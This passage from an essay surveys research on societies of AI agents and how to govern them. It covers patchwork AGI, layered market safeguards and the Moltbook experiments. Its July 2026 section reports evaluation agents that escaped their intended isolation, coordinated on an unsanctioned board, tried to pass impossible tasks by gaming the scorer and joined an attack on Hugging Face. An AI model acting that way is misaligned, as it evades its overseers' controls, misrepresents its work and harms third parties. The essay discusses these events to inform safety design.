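Early evidence suggests that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people who can afford the best assistant might gain a little on every purchase.

### The patchwork hypothesis

A later paper from several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite Drexler's model as a precedent. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. Their example is a financial report:

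1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

No agent in the example could write the report alone. With enough agents, and standard protocols that let them find and call each other, the network might be able to do nearly anything. It could gain this ability gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice at first, because most tests measure one model at a time. The network could also include people, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people do only narrow jobs.

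The economic argument for a patchwork is that the best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. This seems right for routine work but less convincing for the hardest problems, which matter most for superintelligence, because someone who wants to prove a famous conjecture will pay for the best model available. The hypothesis also relied on the weaknesses of models in 2025, when most couldn't reliably finish software tasks that took a person more than three hours. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI helped translate a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. As individual models improve, a patchwork becomes less necessary to fill the gaps in their skills.

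No single developer would be in charge of a patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues propose to control the market in which the agents meet. They describe four layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents interact | Insulation from the open internet, taxes on harm to others, circuit breakers, verified identities |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for each agent | Resistance to malicious prompts, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
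| Monitoring and oversight | Catch new kinds of failure | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, searches for clusters of agents that may be becoming generally intelligent |
| Regulation | Add outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power, international standards |

The first layer borrows most from economics. For example, if agents share a database, an agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes searches worse for the others. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for new information that others can verify. It could also require agents to deposit money before they take on risky jobs, which they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would start by raising fees or slowing service for a few agents and could go as far as pausing the whole market.

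Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. The paper suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but it acknowledges that the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance.

Several layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all of them. If all four rely on copies of the same model to recognise danger, they may miss the same actions, and as many as one in ten could get through.

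### A plural intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the vision of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy, in which a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy. They expect the next jump to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and combine the results.

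In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different perspectives, and that these debates partly explain why the models do better on hard problems. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning is social even within one mind. But the finding supports the opposing view at least as well, since a model that can hold the debate by itself has less need of a society. Yudkowsky's objection to extrapolating from the economy also applies to their historical argument, because nobody in the past could redesign a brain.

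*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a better reason to expect groups to outperform single agents, which is that diverse groups keep pursuing more hypotheses. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and by 1984 they had strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. A more uniform profession might have dropped the idea. However, this argument depends on diversity, so it gives no reason to prefer a thousand copies of a model to a single copy.

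Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. The agents might form automated corporations with aims of their own, or trade in markets. Central control may work better than it does among people, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of managers. Specialisation could also free resources to run more agents, which could then specialise further. So far, agents have often gained more from working in parallel than from specialising, since the specialists tend to be one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much else identical models can gain from working as a group.

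### Whether agent societies beat their best member

Li and colleagues tested Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They created accounts that looked like ordinary agents and posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects. The table compares the results with those of two models that Moltbook agents often used, each working alone (percentage correct):

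| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 that drew comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Moltbook, at least one correct comment | 0.19 | 11.4 |
| Moltbook, discussion as a whole correct | 0.14 | 8.6 |

The society did worse than either model, but the first column mostly measures whether anyone answered. In the second column, the gap between Claude and the best comments is only three questions.

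An easier test suggests that low participation limited the agents more than lack of ability. Li and colleagues posted 103 school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents did not reply to 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 answers they attempted were right. Posting a question on Moltbook is like announcing a problem to the world economy without offering a prize for solving it.

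Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of AI agents' discussions limits their collective intelligence (*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*). Among the 174,458 active Moltbook agents they analysed, a typical discussion consisted of a popular agent and spectators that did not interact with each other. On a scale where 1 means that all members of a group are equally active, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people who wore sensors at a conference. They also flagged about two thirds of the agents as probable puppet accounts, so Moltbook may be a poor sample of what agents can do together.

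They then ran 1,040 simulations of how a norm spreads among 100 simple agents. When 5% of the agents started with the norm, it reached over 90% of those who met in pairs but less than 2% of those who met in threes. When 15% started with it, it reached 97% of those who met in threes.

Lu and colleagues conclude that connections limit collective behaviour more than the agents' intelligence does. Their simulations are weak evidence for this because the rules built in much of the difference between pairs and larger groups. One contact could convert an agent in a pair, but in a larger group it took a majority. In an experiment with 22 language models, the groups' structure hardly varied between models, but the researchers had fixed that structure. Adoption of the norm ranged from almost none to almost everyone, depending on the model, so the individual agents evidently mattered a lot. Lu and colleagues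 acknowledge that they measured the spread of a norm, not whether groups solve problems better than their best member.

One problem-solving task in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which narrowed down the answer. Four copies of a small model read four cards each, a program checked their reports against the cards, and a final copy chose an answer from the combined list. This team scored 58 percentage points higher than a related model almost nine times as large that had the same number of calls. When three copies read only two cards each, and so missed many clues, the team got 26% right.

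In another of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same mistake, and neither voting nor debate corrected it. A team that checked each report against the original record beat the large model by 68 points.

Better models needed the rules less. In three further tasks, the rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal but added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could do the same sorting by itself. The tasks were artificial, and these last comparisons used only ten runs each. The pattern still makes sense, because organisation helps most when no member has all the information or when nobody checks what the members say. A model that can read and check everything itself gains less.

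### The July 2026 incident

The strongest evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in its evaluation and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts, so some of the figures are estimates.

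Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and aimed to get a passing score from the automated scorer anyway. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work.

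Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so the group seems to have passed the test that Moltbook failed. The difference may be that these agents had a common problem and expected to gain from solving it.

The board was more like a firm than a market. It had a division of labour and something like a manager, and the agents shared their work without charging for it, so they had no prices by which to judge which work was most valuable. But nobody owned the board, and the coordinator had no wages to offer. The nearest human equivalent is probably a volunteer project, such as free software that strangers write together.

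Large volunteer projects usually suffer from free riding, in which people enjoy the results and leave the work to others. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, says that the agents didn't free ride and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This makes the group look more like an agent in List's sense. Each member's wish to pass explains most of what happened, much as strikers' own aims explain a strike, but it doesn't explain why some took that risk. They may have given up little, however, because according to Wijk and colleagues, some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

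The incident also shows the danger of relying on insulation, the first measure in the market layer of *Distributional AGI Safety*. OpenAI had meant to stop the agents from talking to each other at all.

### Copies and correlated errors

Agents can be much more alike than any group of people. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agreement between agents that share a model may be weak evidence, because they may share the model's mistakes too. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n agents make equally accurate estimates and the errors of any two correlate at r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

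n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents are only as useful as two independent ones, and adding another million would hardly help. The correlation will vary with the task, and giving the agents different data or instructions can lower it. Correlation also matters less where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, because only one agent has to be right.

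The same problem affects prices. Ann and Ben's betting market combined two opinions because Ann and Ben disagreed. Two copies of one model with the same information and belief would have no reason to bet against each other, and any price they agreed on would reflect a single opinion. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's.

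Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model are less likely to work against each other, which would save whoever runs them much of what firms spend on supervision. This would benefit the public only if the agents' shared aims are good.

### Whether agents need prices

Hayek thought an economy needed prices because nobody could send all its scattered knowledge to one place. Agents that share memory at high bandwidth could send far more of it than people can. An agent that buys tin for a cannery might read a flooded mine's repair schedule and learn when the mine will reopen, which it couldn't learn from the price of tin. Copies of an agent that share a goal would also work for each other without payment.

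Reading still takes time and computing power. If each of 1,000 agents sent a one-page report to every other agent, together they would have to read 999,000 pages. They would need summaries, and a price is a very short one. The agents in the July incident had a common aim and could write to each other freely, but they still wasted work, and their coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

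Prices also settle conflicts between people, and more bandwidth between agents wouldn't remove those conflicts. Even if the two assistants shared everything they knew about the holiday flat, their users would still both want it. Each assistant would also have a reason to hide how much its user was willing to pay. Agents that serve different owners will need prices or some other rule for deciding who gets what.

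In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using markets is costly because buyers have to find sellers, negotiate and enforce contracts. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside. AI could lower both costs. Large organisations become easier to run when agents can be copied and can share information quickly, but agents can also find sellers and draw up contracts very cheaply. If the first effect is much larger, an economy of agents could consolidate into a few enormous firms, or even one, and a patchwork AGI would then have become the kind of single powerful system it was meant to avoid.

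### Which tools of economics carry over

Economists' tools for governing markets make different assumptions about the people in them, so some suit AI agents better than others:

| Tool | How well it suits AI agents |
|---|---|
| Taxes on harm to others | Well, if someone can measure the harm and the agents respond to costs |
| Circuit breakers | Well, while people control the place where the agents meet |
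| Audits | Well, but only if the auditor can recognise a false report |
| Deposits and fines | Only if an identifiable owner loses the money |
| Reputation | Less well, because an owner can replace an agent with a copy under a new name |
| Votes and second opinions | Poorly among copies of one model |
| Laws against price-fixing | Less well, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating |

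In Han's simulations, inspecting 10% of reports raised a group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, but penalties of any size had no effect when inspectors couldn't tell which reports were false. The dishonest reporters were simple programs. When Han gave language models a chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, but the July incident shows that other models can be much less cooperative.

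A fine may not deter an AI agent directly, because the agent may act to raise its score and not to save its owner money. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore tie each agent's identity to a verified legal owner, and Törnberg likewise wants people or organisations to be accountable. A fine then gives the owner a reason to retrain or replace the agent. This process is too slow to stop an attack that lasts a few days, but the prospect of a fine might make owners more careful beforehand.

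Evans and colleagues propose adding checks and balances between AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI could check a government agency's risk assessments. Checks and balances work among people partly because officials have different loyalties and careers. If the department and the company bought their systems from the same developer, the auditing system might have the same blind spots as the hiring algorithm.
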